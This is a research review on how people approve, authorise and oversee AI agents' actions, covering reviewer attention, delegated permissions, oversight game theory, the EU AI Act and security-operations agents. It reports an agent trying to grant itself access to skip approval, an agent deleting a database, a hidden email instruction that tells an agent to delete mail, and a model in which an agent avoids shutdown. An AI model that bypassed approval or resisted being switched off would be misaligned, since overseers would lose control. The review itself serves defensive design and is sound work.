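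The simulated savings deserve less weight than the proofs. The adjustable threshold cost 55 per cent less than a fixed one, but the fixed threshold was a weak comparison because it left the five reviewers almost idle while the system made many severe errors. A policy that responded to the queue but not to changes in reliability achieved 97 per cent of the saving, but responding to reliability as well reduced the severe error rate from 4.7 to 2.5 per cent. Wang and Rachev also give the team's capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, although five people handling 1.2 cases a minute each can manage only 6.

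When reviewers are busy, Wang and Rachev's system makes more decisions itself, while Besanson's refuses any request nobody has answered. Wang and Rachev's approach makes sense in content moderation, their main example, where a delay can be as harmful as a mistake. When an agent wants to delete shared data, waiting usually does little harm, and a wrong deletion may be permanent. A program that ran more deletions whenever the reviewer was busy would also give attackers a reason to keep the reviewer busy.

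### Several agents sharing one person

A programmer working alone can still face a queue when running several agents at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study how such agents should share one person's attention. In their model, each agent lacks one fact it needs for its task. At each step, it can search existing records for the fact or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. It can also ask the person a question, keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

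The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per step. The model has separate penalties for interrupting the person and for the time an answer takes, so an agent that withdraws a question incurs only the interruption penalty. Each search and each step of delay also carries a penalty.

Repeated searches become less promising, because every failure makes it more likely that the fact is not in the records. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the records contain it, and a search finds a recorded fact half the time, the chance of success is 30 per cent on the first search, 21 per cent on the second and 14 per cent on the third. An agent that has asked its question and has no other work left should use the steps when the person is unavailable to search again, as long as

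$$q\left(h+\frac{w}{a}\right)>g$$

Here *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds, *h* the cost of the person's answer, *w* the cost of each step of delay, *a* the probability that the person is available at any step, and *g* the cost of a search. A successful search avoids the need for the person's answer and an average wait of 1/*a* steps. If *h* and *w* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.1, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

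The interruption charge determines when the agent should ask. With the same numbers and a charge of 1.5 or less, it should ask at once and search while it waits. With a charge of 8, it should ask only after three failed searches.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas a search would interrupt that work. In one example, adding one step of other work raised the probability that the person had to answer from 50 to 75 per cent. Letting agents withdraw questions can have the same effect, because asking early then commits them to less. In another example, allowing withdrawal raised the probability by the same amount and slightly lowered the total cost. Counting an agent's questions is therefore a poor way to judge how well it uses a person's time.

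When several agents have questions, which one the reviewer should answer first can depend on all the others. Suppose that agent A has an urgent task and can probably find its answer in the records, while agent B probably can't. If these are the only two agents, the reviewer should help A first. If there is also an agent C, which can get its answer only from the reviewer, the reviewer should help B while A searches, because B and C will probably both need the reviewer and A probably won't. No score calculated for each task separately can give the right order in both cases.

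Wang, Liu and Wang therefore add a penalty to each question for the delay it causes other agents. For every pair of tasks, they calculate the lowest expected cost if the two share one person and subtract the cost if each has its own person. If both agents can only wait for an answer, the penalty is the smaller delay cost multiplied by the average time until the person is available. For delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the penalty is 1 × 2 = 2.

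In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this policy cost an average of 0.07 per cent more than the best possible one. It cost 18 to 31 per cent less than three simple rules, such as always asking. It cost only 1.1 per cent less than a policy that planned each task well but ignored delays to other tasks, though in a separate test with 48 tasks the difference was 12.1 per cent. Accounting for those delays therefore matters most for someone who supervises many agents.

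The researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol agents carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a script playing the person. When searches were expensive, pricing the questions saved 11.2 per cent compared with ignoring the delays if the person was seldom available, but nothing if the person was always available. The 11.2 per cent is an average over only ten groups, whose results varied widely.

The model fits questions about missing facts better than security decisions. An agent can look up who created a branch, but not whether the user will accept its deletion. When only the person can answer and the agents have no other work, the best policy is to answer the question with the highest delay penalty first. This puts urgent requests ahead of dangerous ones. The model also assumes that every answer is correct, even a hurried one.

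### Which numbers come from people

The models need several facts about reviewers, and researchers have measured only some of them.

| Quantity | Measured in people | Assumed in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for agents' dangerous commands | 13.6% among Anthropic's testers | Turan: 100% when fresh; Wang and Rachev: people are always right |
| Decline during a session | About 17% to 5% among the same testers; 78% to 66% for mammogram readers | Turan: a straight-line fall to 20%; Zhang and colleagues: a warm-up, then an S-shaped fall |
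| Recovery after rest | Partial after a day, for warnings about phone apps | Turan: none; Zhang and colleagues: complete between sessions |
| Time per answer | About 8 seconds in Yan's simulated day of email and errands | 2 minutes on average in the queue example |
| Cost of an interruption | Not measured in these studies | The researchers choose a value |
| How often the person is available | Not measured in these studies | Wang, Liu and Wang: the same probability at every step |

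Of these, the decline in attention matters most for Turan's result, but the evidence for agents consists of two data points from different people. They cannot show whether attention falls gradually or suddenly, or how many requests a person can answer before it starts to fall. Turan proposes a study that would fit the curve to data from real reviewers.

At 8 seconds per answer, a person could handle 450 requests an hour and waiting would rarely be a problem, but the people in Yan's study who answered at that speed approved about 40 per cent of the overreach they saw. A reviewer can shorten a long queue by reading less, and none of these models includes that choice. Wang and Rachev suggest studying reviewers whose speed or accuracy falls as the backlog grows, but a reviewer under pressure may well become faster and less accurate at once, which would keep the queue short while more overreach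 was approved.

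## Who has the authority to approve, and what an approval covers

The models of attention assume that whoever answers a request has the right to decide. But a programmer who approves the deletion of old branches may have no right to delete a colleague's work, however alert and well informed they are. Organisations therefore need to decide what an agent may do on a person's behalf, whose approval counts, and exactly which action an approval covers.

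### Authority as an overlap

Delegated authority is the part of a person's own permissions that an agent may use on that person's behalf. An agent should hold no permission that the user lacks, and none that the user has withheld. Let *P* be the set of actions the user may take and *G*<sub>1</sub> the set the user has granted to the agent. If that agent passes work to a second one, *G*<sub>2</sub> is what it hands over, and so on. The authority of the *n*th agent at time *t* is then

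$$A_n(t)=P(t)\cap G_1(t)\cap G_2(t)\cap\cdots\cap G_n(t)$$

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines an agent's authority in this way and counts only unexpired permissions. Adding another set to an intersection can never enlarge it, so lengthening a chain of agents can remove permissions but not add them.

Suppose the user created eight of the 14 old branches, colleagues created the other six, and the server lets people delete only their own. If the user tells the agent to delete all 14, the agent may delete only the user's eight. If the agent then asks a second agent to delete the five of those whose names begin with "test", the second agent may delete only those five.

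*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a way to limit coding agents' permissions. Before the agent reads any of the project's files, a program predicts which permissions the task needs and sets them as the maximum for the whole task. An agent that creates a sub-agent proposes how much of that authority to pass on. A malicious file cannot raise the maximum, though it might still influence how the agent divides the permissions within it.

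An overlap limits each action separately, but harm can come from a combination of actions. For example, an agent with permission to read a confidential record and to send email could leak the record by doing both. Tallam's design therefore also takes into account what the agent has already done in the session. In tests of the design's core program, permissions narrowed correctly in every trial, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design with working agents.

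### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem occurs when a program with wide permissions is led to use them for someone who lacks them. In the branch case, this happens if the agent logs in with the team's administrator account. The server applies that account's permissions and deletes all 14 branches, including the six that the user could not have deleted. The log records only the administrator account, so the colleagues cannot tell who requested the deletion.

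An agent can try to bypass approval even when no attacker is involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala's remedy is to give the agent a connection that can only check permissions, and to have a separate service change them after the right person has approved. That service takes the user account and access level from the stored approval and ignores what the agent says they are.

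Common software for building agents leaves authorization to the developer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools an agent can see, but Mellafe Zuvic finds that agent frameworks do not check whether the agent has authority to make each call with its actual inputs. An agent with a payment tool can therefore pay anyone unless the developer adds a check.

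### What an approval should record

An approval is a record of who approved, which agent may act, the action, its target, its parameters, any conditions, and when the permission expires. Let *R* be such a record and *x* the action the agent now proposes. The action may run only if

$$x\in A_n(t)\;\wedge\;x\in Q(t)\;\wedge\;x\text{ matches }R\;\wedge\;K_R(t)\;\wedge\;t\le e_R\;\wedge\;R\text{ is unused}$$

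Here *Q* is the set of actions the approver has the right to approve, *K<sub>R</sub>* is true if the conditions hold, and *e<sub>R</sub>* is the expiry time. The program must apply this test just before the action runs, because any part of it can change after the person approves.

Suppose the user approves deleting one branch, `login-test`, at 10:00. A colleague uploads new work to it at 10:03, and the agent sends the delete command at 10:04.

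| Part of the record | Approved at 10:00 | Found at 10:04 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | The user, who created the branch | Still has the right to delete it | Yes |
| Agent | The coding agent in this session | The same | Yes |
| Action | Delete | Delete | Yes |
| Target | `login-test` on the shared server, at the version shown | Same name, newer version | No |
| Parameters | This branch only | This branch only | Yes |
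| Condition | No changes for 90 days | Changed one minute ago | No |
| Expiry | 10:05 | One minute left | Yes |

The program blocks the command, and the agent has to ask again. A program that compared only branch names would have deleted the colleague's new work. Recording a search pattern would be worse, because a branch that somebody created at 10:02 might match it. The server should also compare the version and delete the branch in a single step, so that nobody can change the branch between the check and the deletion.

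Tsipursky describes a similar case in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*. An employee approves a machinery purchase, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a new delivery address. Tsipursky would cancel the approval if the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions change materially.

It is difficult to decide which changes are material enough to cancel an approval. If every small change does, the user gets more requests and probably reads each one less carefully. It is better for the user to approve a limit, such as a maximum price, where the exact value doesn't matter, and a specific value, such as the recipient, where it does.

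An approval should also work only once, because some actions, such as paying an invoice, do extra harm when repeated. In Vuppala's design, resubmitting a request after a lost connection returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

### What existing standards supply

Developers can build much of this record with OAuth, a family of standards that lets an application use someone's account without their password. The application receives an access token and sends it with each call.

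*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines Token Exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. If the new token lets the program impersonate a user, the service that receives it cannot tell the two apart. A delegation token instead identifies both the user and the program acting for them. An "act" field identifies the current actor, and a "may_act" field can state in advance who may act for the user. With a delegation token, a code server could distinguish an agent's deletions from its user's and apply stricter rules to the agent's.

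The "act" field can also list earlier agents in a chain, but Jones and colleagues forbid services to use these earlier actors when deciding on access. The service at the end of the chain therefore cannot use the list to correct a mistake, so the server that issues each new token has to calculate the overlap and write the narrower permissions into the token.

Two proposals from 2026 try to fill gaps in this standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of OAuth token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says that Token Exchange lacks common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors as it grows. Both were drafts, so companies could not assume that other companies' systems would follow them.

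A second standard, *RFC 9396* by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets a request specify the action and its target. Ordinary OAuth permissions, called scopes, are broad, such as permission to read a profile. The standard's Rich Authorization Requests can name a single transaction, such as a payment of €123.50 to one merchant. A code server could define a similar request to delete one version of one branch.

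Developers using this format can accidentally request more permission than they intend, because a request that lists several actions and several kinds of data covers every combination of them. For example, a request that lists "read" and "delete" for both local and server branches includes permission to delete on the server. An agent that only needs to read server branches and delete local ones has to send two separate entries.

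Lodderstedt and colleagues also provide no general way to tell whether one request is for broader permissions than another, because each service defines its own fields. A program can easily find the overlap between lists of branches on one server, but it needs each service's rules to compare permissions from different services.

Neither standard specifies what a user may delegate or whether a colleague's consent is needed. The organisation has to write those rules, and the service that holds the data has to enforce them.

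### Proof that a person approved

An agent that controls the user's screen could click "approve" on its own requests. For routine requests, Vuppala accepts a signed-in session as enough evidence of a person's consent. For riskier ones, he wants evidence the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key stored on a device) or a face scan that checks for a live person.

Stronger proof that a person gave the approval makes sense where a false approval could do serious harm and the agent, or malicious software, could give the approval itself. Deleting shared branches that nobody can restore would probably justify it, but deleting a local copy would not. A face scan proves only that the right person was present, and that person may still approve something harmful. Anthropic's 1,053 human testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Tsipursky warns that extra verification can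 create more confidence than accountability, and suggests a test in which an agent quietly changes a term after approval.

### Working out the least an agent needs

To grant an agent as few permissions as possible, a user has to know what the task requires. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates this for agents that use services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent submits a plan, and a program works out the smallest set of permissions that covers it. If the user has not already granted them, the program asks whether to allow them once, for the session or always. The agent gets a session token instead of the user's real credentials, and MiniScope checks each call before forwarding it.

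To find the smallest set, MiniScope gives each scope a cost equal to the number of operations it allows. Let *x<sub>v</sub>* be 1 if the program chooses scope *v* and 0 otherwise. The program solves

$$\min\sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v\qquad\text{so that, for every call }i,\quad\sum_{v\text{ covers }i}x_v\ge 1$$

This takes some calculation because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one route in the scope hierarchy.

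Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent's first plan needs only permission to read. When the agent adds the deletion, MiniScope has to ask the user for full access to the mailbox, which gives the user a chance to notice the attack. If the user had already granted full access, the agent would delete the email without a new request.

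Zhu and colleagues tested the program on invented tasks for ten real services. It added 1 to 6 per cent to the time a task took. Commercial language models from 2025 chose the smallest set on their own in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and newer models would probably do better. The researchers also found six connections in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and the extra scopes allowed it to change and delete email.

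The calculation treats all operations as equally dangerous, so it ranks a scope with one deletion command as narrower than a scope with ten read commands. It also ignores how much data a scope covers. In Google Calendar, permission to read only public events ranks as broader than permission to read all events, because it supports more operations. Zhu and colleagues allow developers to substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the smallest set is unique. If two sets tie, the program's choice between them may matter to the user.

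MiniScope also assumes that users decide correctly. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18 and 60 per cent of tasks needed confirmation, depending on the simulated user's habits. Nobody measured how carefully real people would read the confirmation requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends counting wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

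### Games between an agent and its overseer

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they do not determine when it will consult a person about an action it could take alone. Game theorists study the incentives on both sides. In a model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person stop it. The robot wants whatever the person wants but is unsure of the action's value to the person, *U*. The person knows *U* and stops the action if it is negative. The three choices are worth

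$$\text{act: }\mathbb{E}[U]\qquad\text{switch off: }0\qquad\text{ask: }\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$$

Asking is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative. Suppose an agent believes that deleting the branches has a 95 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −100. Acting at once is worth 4.5 on average. Asking is worth 9.5, because the user would prevent the loss.

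The result depends on the user deciding well. Suppose the user refuses 3 per cent of harmless deletions. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the average among Anthropic's testers, asking is worth about 4.9, slightly more than acting. At 5 per cent, the testers' rate after 50 or more requests, asking is worth just under 4.5, so an agent that cared only about the user's interests would stop asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error but assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The testers' approval of clearly dangerous commands casts doubt on that assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of error and any beliefs the robot might have.

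A robot can also have less reason to defer when it knows things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that such a robot should sometimes avoid being switched off, even when it serves a perfectly rational person. Letting the two communicate a little can make the robot defer less.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to a series of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee.

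| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The action runs | The action runs |
| Agent asks | The action runs | The person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The person cannot stop an agent that chooses to act. Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the person cannot lose as a result. The proof requires that a single shared function capture what each side gains from changing its own behaviour, and that the person not benefit merely from being asked. Both conditions hold if the two sides have identical goals, but the result is then almost true by definition. If each side also has private gains or losses of up to *κ* per step, the person's loss can reach 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight each step carries relative to the one before. With *γ* at 0.99, that is 400*κ*, so a small difference in goals can allow a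 large loss over time.

Overman and Bayati also trained two language models to play the game, one as the agent and the other as the person, on 144 scenarios built from simulated tool use, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On scenarios held back from training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the simulated person oversaw at 99.8 and 2.7 per cent. The training scenarios specified how likely and how serious each harm was, and the simulated person did not get tired. The two models learned to coordinate, but the experiment did not test whether a programmer would do the same.

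*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how a supervisor and an agent with identical goals can still let a harmful action run. In one example, the supervisor believes that an action has a 70 per cent chance of a gain of 430 and a 30 per cent chance of a loss of 840. The average is a gain of 49, so the supervisor would let the action run even if the agent asked. The agent knows that the action is harmful, but asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change the supervisor's decision, so the agent does not ask and the harm occurs. If the supervisor understood a request as a sign of danger, the agent would ask and the supervisor would stop the action.

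Tong's result is another reason to keep requests rare, because a user who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has learned that a request doesn't signal danger. Agents could give a separate, rare warning when they detect harm themselves, though an agent that reliably reported such harm could often avoid causing it.

All these models leave out features of real approval decisions that matter for security. The person in each model acts for one set of interests, but a real programmer may be making decisions that affect colleagues' branches. None of the models includes fatigue or deadlines. The modeled agent also cares at least partly about the person's interests, whereas OpenAI acknowledges that training an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to get around approval.

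### Who may approve for others, and who may stop

In an organisation, the person who asks for an action is often the wrong person to approve it. If a user asks an agent to delete fourteen branches but created only eight of them, the user can approve deleting those eight. Deleting the other six needs the consent of the colleagues who created them or of someone responsible for the whole project. Vuppala's design checks the approver's authority again when the action runs, because people change jobs. It also names a substitute for when the approver is away, so that people don't bypass approval because an action is urgent.

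Some actions justify approval by two people. If each caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 25 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because people tend to miss the same things and each may rely on the other. The case for two-person approval is stronger when one person might be dishonest or deceived. In Anthropic's exercise, an employee ran a malicious prompt without realising it, and a second person who saw only "send these credentials to this outside address" might have refused.

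An organisation can make it harder for two approvers to rely on each other by giving them separate jobs, such as having one check the target and the other check that a backup exists. It could also name one person who answers for the final decision.

More people should have the authority to stop an agent than to approve its actions, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a wrong approval. Anyone whose data an agent is changing should be able to halt it, and a smaller group should decide whether it resumes. The exception is an action that is dangerous to leave half finished, such as moving a database. The organisation needs a procedure for safely stopping such an action before it begins.

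Authority to stop an agent does little good if the order takes effect too late. Suppose a company can stop an agent's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast enough to be useful against an agent that works for hours, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds. The 35 seconds also exclude the time a person takes to notice a problem and decide to act. Even after the output stops, a command the agent has already started may keep running.

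### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in areas the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The category normally covers an agent that ranks job applicants, but usually not an ordinary coding agent that deletes branches.

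Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

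- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also prohibits acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

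Article 26 adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

A routine click would be weak evidence of compliance. A "yes" or "no" prompt beside a command the reviewer cannot interpret does not let them understand the output, and a reviewer whose employer punishes refusals lacks real authority. However, the Act sets no minimum catch rate or reading time, so a provider that supplied clear information, training materials and a working stop button could argue that it had met its design duty even if a particular reviewer clicked without reading.

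That argument is harder to make once the provider or deployer has measured how well its reviewers catch dangerous actions. The Act requires effective oversight and names over-reliance as a danger, so a company that knew its reviewers missed 86 per cent of dangerous actions would struggle to defend an approval button as its main safeguard. Courts have not settled the point because the duties do not yet apply.

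Besanson proposes turning Article 14 into a check that runs before an agent's action and leaves a record, but stresses that this does not certify legal compliance. Such a record can prove that an authorised person approved the exact action before it ran, but not that the person understood it. To judge whether they did, the company would need evidence of how well its reviewers detect dangerous actions.

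## Agents in security operations centres

An agent in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, makes security decisions as its main job, whereas a coding agent makes them in the course of other work. Monitoring tools raise alerts, for example when one account logs in from two distant countries within minutes. Junior analysts sort the alerts and pass on the suspicious ones. More senior analysts investigate those and, if they find an attack, contain it by cutting a machine off from the network or disabling an account. Agents can now do parts of all this work. Making an agent wait for a person before it deletes old branches is usually safe, but making it wait before it contains an attack gives the attacker more time.

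### False alarms before language models

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 SOC practitioners and interviews with 21 at seven SOCs. The figure in the title is one interviewee's estimate. One survey respondent likewise said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, but another said that 50 in 200 were.

Most of the false alarms were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what it is looking for but the cause is innocent. One customer sold a kind of folding table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. Recognising such alarms as false takes knowledge of the business, so a better detector would not help much. Analysts sometimes lack that knowledge too. At one SOC, they puzzled over a flood of unusual network traffic until they learned that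 colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

Alahmadi and colleagues found that most SOCs avoided automatic responses because a false alarm could disrupt the business. Similar caution hurt the American retailer Target in 2013. Its new detection tool spotted malware that was stealing customers' card details, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

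### Who decides at each stage

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | Sorting alerts | Investigating | Containing an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts read the raw logs | Analysts do it by hand | Analysts do it by hand |
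| 1 | The agent scores alerts; analysts decide | The agent suggests what to look into | The agent recommends an action; analysts approve it |
| 2 | The agent dismisses likely false alarms; analysts check | The agent reconstructs the attack; analysts draw the conclusion | The agent prepares to isolate a critical server and waits for approval |
| 3 | As at level 2, with less checking | The agent identifies the cause; analysts verify it | The agent contains low-risk incidents and refers critical ones |
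| 4 | The agent handles alerts alone | The agent hunts for threats unprompted | The agent contains the attack and restores systems; people audit it later |

A task moves up a level when it is simpler or less risky, or when analysts trust the agent more. Mohsin and colleagues express this as

$$A=1-(\lambda_1C+\lambda_2R)(1-T)$$

Here *A* is autonomy, *C* the task's complexity, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust, all between 0 and 1, and the two *λ*s are weights. Trust depends on the agent's track record, how well it explains itself and how uncertain it is. With both weights at 0.5, a task with a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 0.8 gets an autonomy of 0.58 (level 2) when trust is 0.4. If trust rises to 0.7, autonomy rises to 0.79 (level 3).

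The formula gives odd results at the extremes. A fully trusted agent gets full autonomy however dangerous the task is. An agent that nobody trusts at all still gets an autonomy score of 0.9, enough for level 4, if complexity and risk are both 0.1. The formula also leaves out the harm a delay could cause and whether anyone can undo the action. The levels are useful for describing autonomy, but a SOC needs another way to choose among them.

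### What analysts do with an assistant

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31 per cent concerned computer commands, mostly what a command did, and 22 per cent were requests for help with writing. Only about 4 per cent were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

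Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations. This may be partly because GPT-4 lacked information it needed to judge alerts, as it had no access to the company's systems and analysts could not give it confidential data. The study did not measure whether GPT-4's answers made analysts faster or more accurate.

Newer agents can investigate an alert themselves. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The researchers built an agent that searches the SOC's logs and drafts a report but cannot change anything. Six experienced analysts chose when to use it, and the researchers compared its drafts with the analysts' final reports on 108 alerts.

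The analysts used at least some of the agent's text on 91 per cent of the alerts but kept its verdict on 67 per cent. They deleted its recommended action on 34 alerts. The analysts' knowledge of their own network explains many of the changes. The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, which looks suspicious in a log but is ordinary on a network with many students.

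Banstola and colleagues take such corrections as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant, but nearly all the corrections lowered the agent's verdict. The published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts, and they raised the verdict on only two alerts. All 38 may have been correct, but nobody checked them independently, and wrongly closing an alert can let an attacker stay in the network. The study therefore gives good evidence that experienced analysts will correct an agent that is too suspicious, but very little evidence about whether they would correct one that is not suspicious enough.

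Analysts barely used the agent until it began attaching screenshots of the tools it had consulted. They used it on three alerts in the first four weeks and on 48 per cent of the SOC's alerts in the last four. A language model can invent a search result in text, but this one could not produce images, so analysts could check a claim quickly by looking at the screenshot. Other agents' approval requests could also include screenshots.

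The time savings are less certain. Of the three heaviest users, one closed alerts in a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with their own estimate of 10 to 20 minutes by hand, and another took 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, no faster than that analyst's estimate for complex alerts.

### Agents that close alerts or contain attacks

Some test results make letting an agent sort alerts alone look safer than it would be where attacks are rare. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet, now an old model, recognised all 50 attacks in a set of 100 recorded alerts and 46 of the 50 false alarms. If only one alert in 100 were an attack, a model with the same error rates would flag 792 false alarms for every 100 attacks, so a flagged alert would have about an 11 per cent chance of being real.

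*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports worse results from a simulated network where harmless surprises, such as a reorganisation or a holiday, also set off alerts. A language model closed about 90 per cent of the false alarms. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, which removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue.

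Most of the evidence on containment in live SOCs comes from practitioners' own accounts. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to some alerts, including logins from two distant places. Most of the others wanted an assistant that left decisions to people, and they rated over-reliance as the most serious risk.

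The practitioners disagreed about automatic containment. One analyst thought it too risky. Another thought delay was worse, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. A manager worried that an agent might isolate a critical server and disrupt the business. These views can be reconciled, because wrongly isolating a critical server can do much more harm than wrongly locking an account.

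### When to isolate a hospital server

Suppose an agent sees signs of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment, on a hospital's records server. It can isolate the server at once and have an analyst check afterwards, or leave it connected until the analyst has looked. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *o* the cost of each minute without the server, *w* the minutes the analyst takes, *u* the minutes needed to reconnect the server after a false alarm, and *d* the extra damage a real attack does in each minute of waiting. If the attack is real, the hospital has to isolate the server either way, so the expected costs to compare are

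$$\text{isolate now: }(1-p)\,o\,(w+u)\qquad\qquad\text{wait: }p\,d\,w$$

Isolating at once is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{o(w+u)}{o(w+u)+dw}$$

This example assumes that the analyst takes 30 minutes, and uses invented costs of €1,000 for each minute without the server and €20,000 in damage for each minute of a real attack. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) warns that engineers can need hours to undo a wrong isolation, so the first row of the table allows three and a half hours.

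| Situation | Cost of a wrong isolation | Cost of waiting during a real attack | Isolate at once if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting takes 3.5 hours | €240,000 | €600,000 | 29% |
| Reconnecting is immediate | €30,000 | €600,000 | 5% |
| Reconnecting takes 3.5 hours, but the analyst needs only 5 minutes | €215,000 | €100,000 | 68% |
| An intensive-care server that costs €50,000 a minute; reconnecting is immediate | €1,500,000 | €600,000 | 71% |

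For an alert with an 11 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier calculation, the agent should isolate the server if it can be reconnected immediately, but wait for the analyst if reconnecting takes hours. A hospital that wants faster containment may therefore gain as much from practising how to reconnect its servers as from buying a better detector. In the *SENTINEL-RL* design, each incident record has a script attached for reversing the action.

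Being able to reconnect the intensive-care server easily is not enough, because doing so cannot give patients the care they missed. A narrower action might be enough, such as cutting the server's links to office computers but keeping its links to the ward.

The analyst's own mistakes affect this choice less than one might expect, because the same analyst reviews the alert in both cases. An analyst who would wrongly dismiss a real attack would also wrongly reconnect the server.

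Better evidence can also justify acting at once. *SecODD* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that sees mass renaming of files on a critical server and isolates it, but the renaming is part of an approved data migration. One proposed remedy is to require two independent signs of ransomware. Suppose a second sign appears in 90 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of harmless cases. Seeing both signs would raise the probability of an attack from 11 to 53 per cent, enough to justify isolating the server even if reconnecting it takes hours. But the signs must not share a harmless cause. A migration would produce both mass renaming and heavy disk use, so seeing heavy disk use as well would add little evidence of an attack.

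*SecODD* also proposes reducing the agent's autonomy when it has no information about planned changes, and suspending its authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of system. These rules move a task down a level. Mohsin and colleagues' formula would do that only if analysts lowered their trust soon enough.

Containment also fails if people undo it. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) found that, in tests on a practice network, users turned machines back on after the defending agent turned them off. An agent that isolates a computer on a hospital ward should at least tell the staff there why it did so and whom to call.

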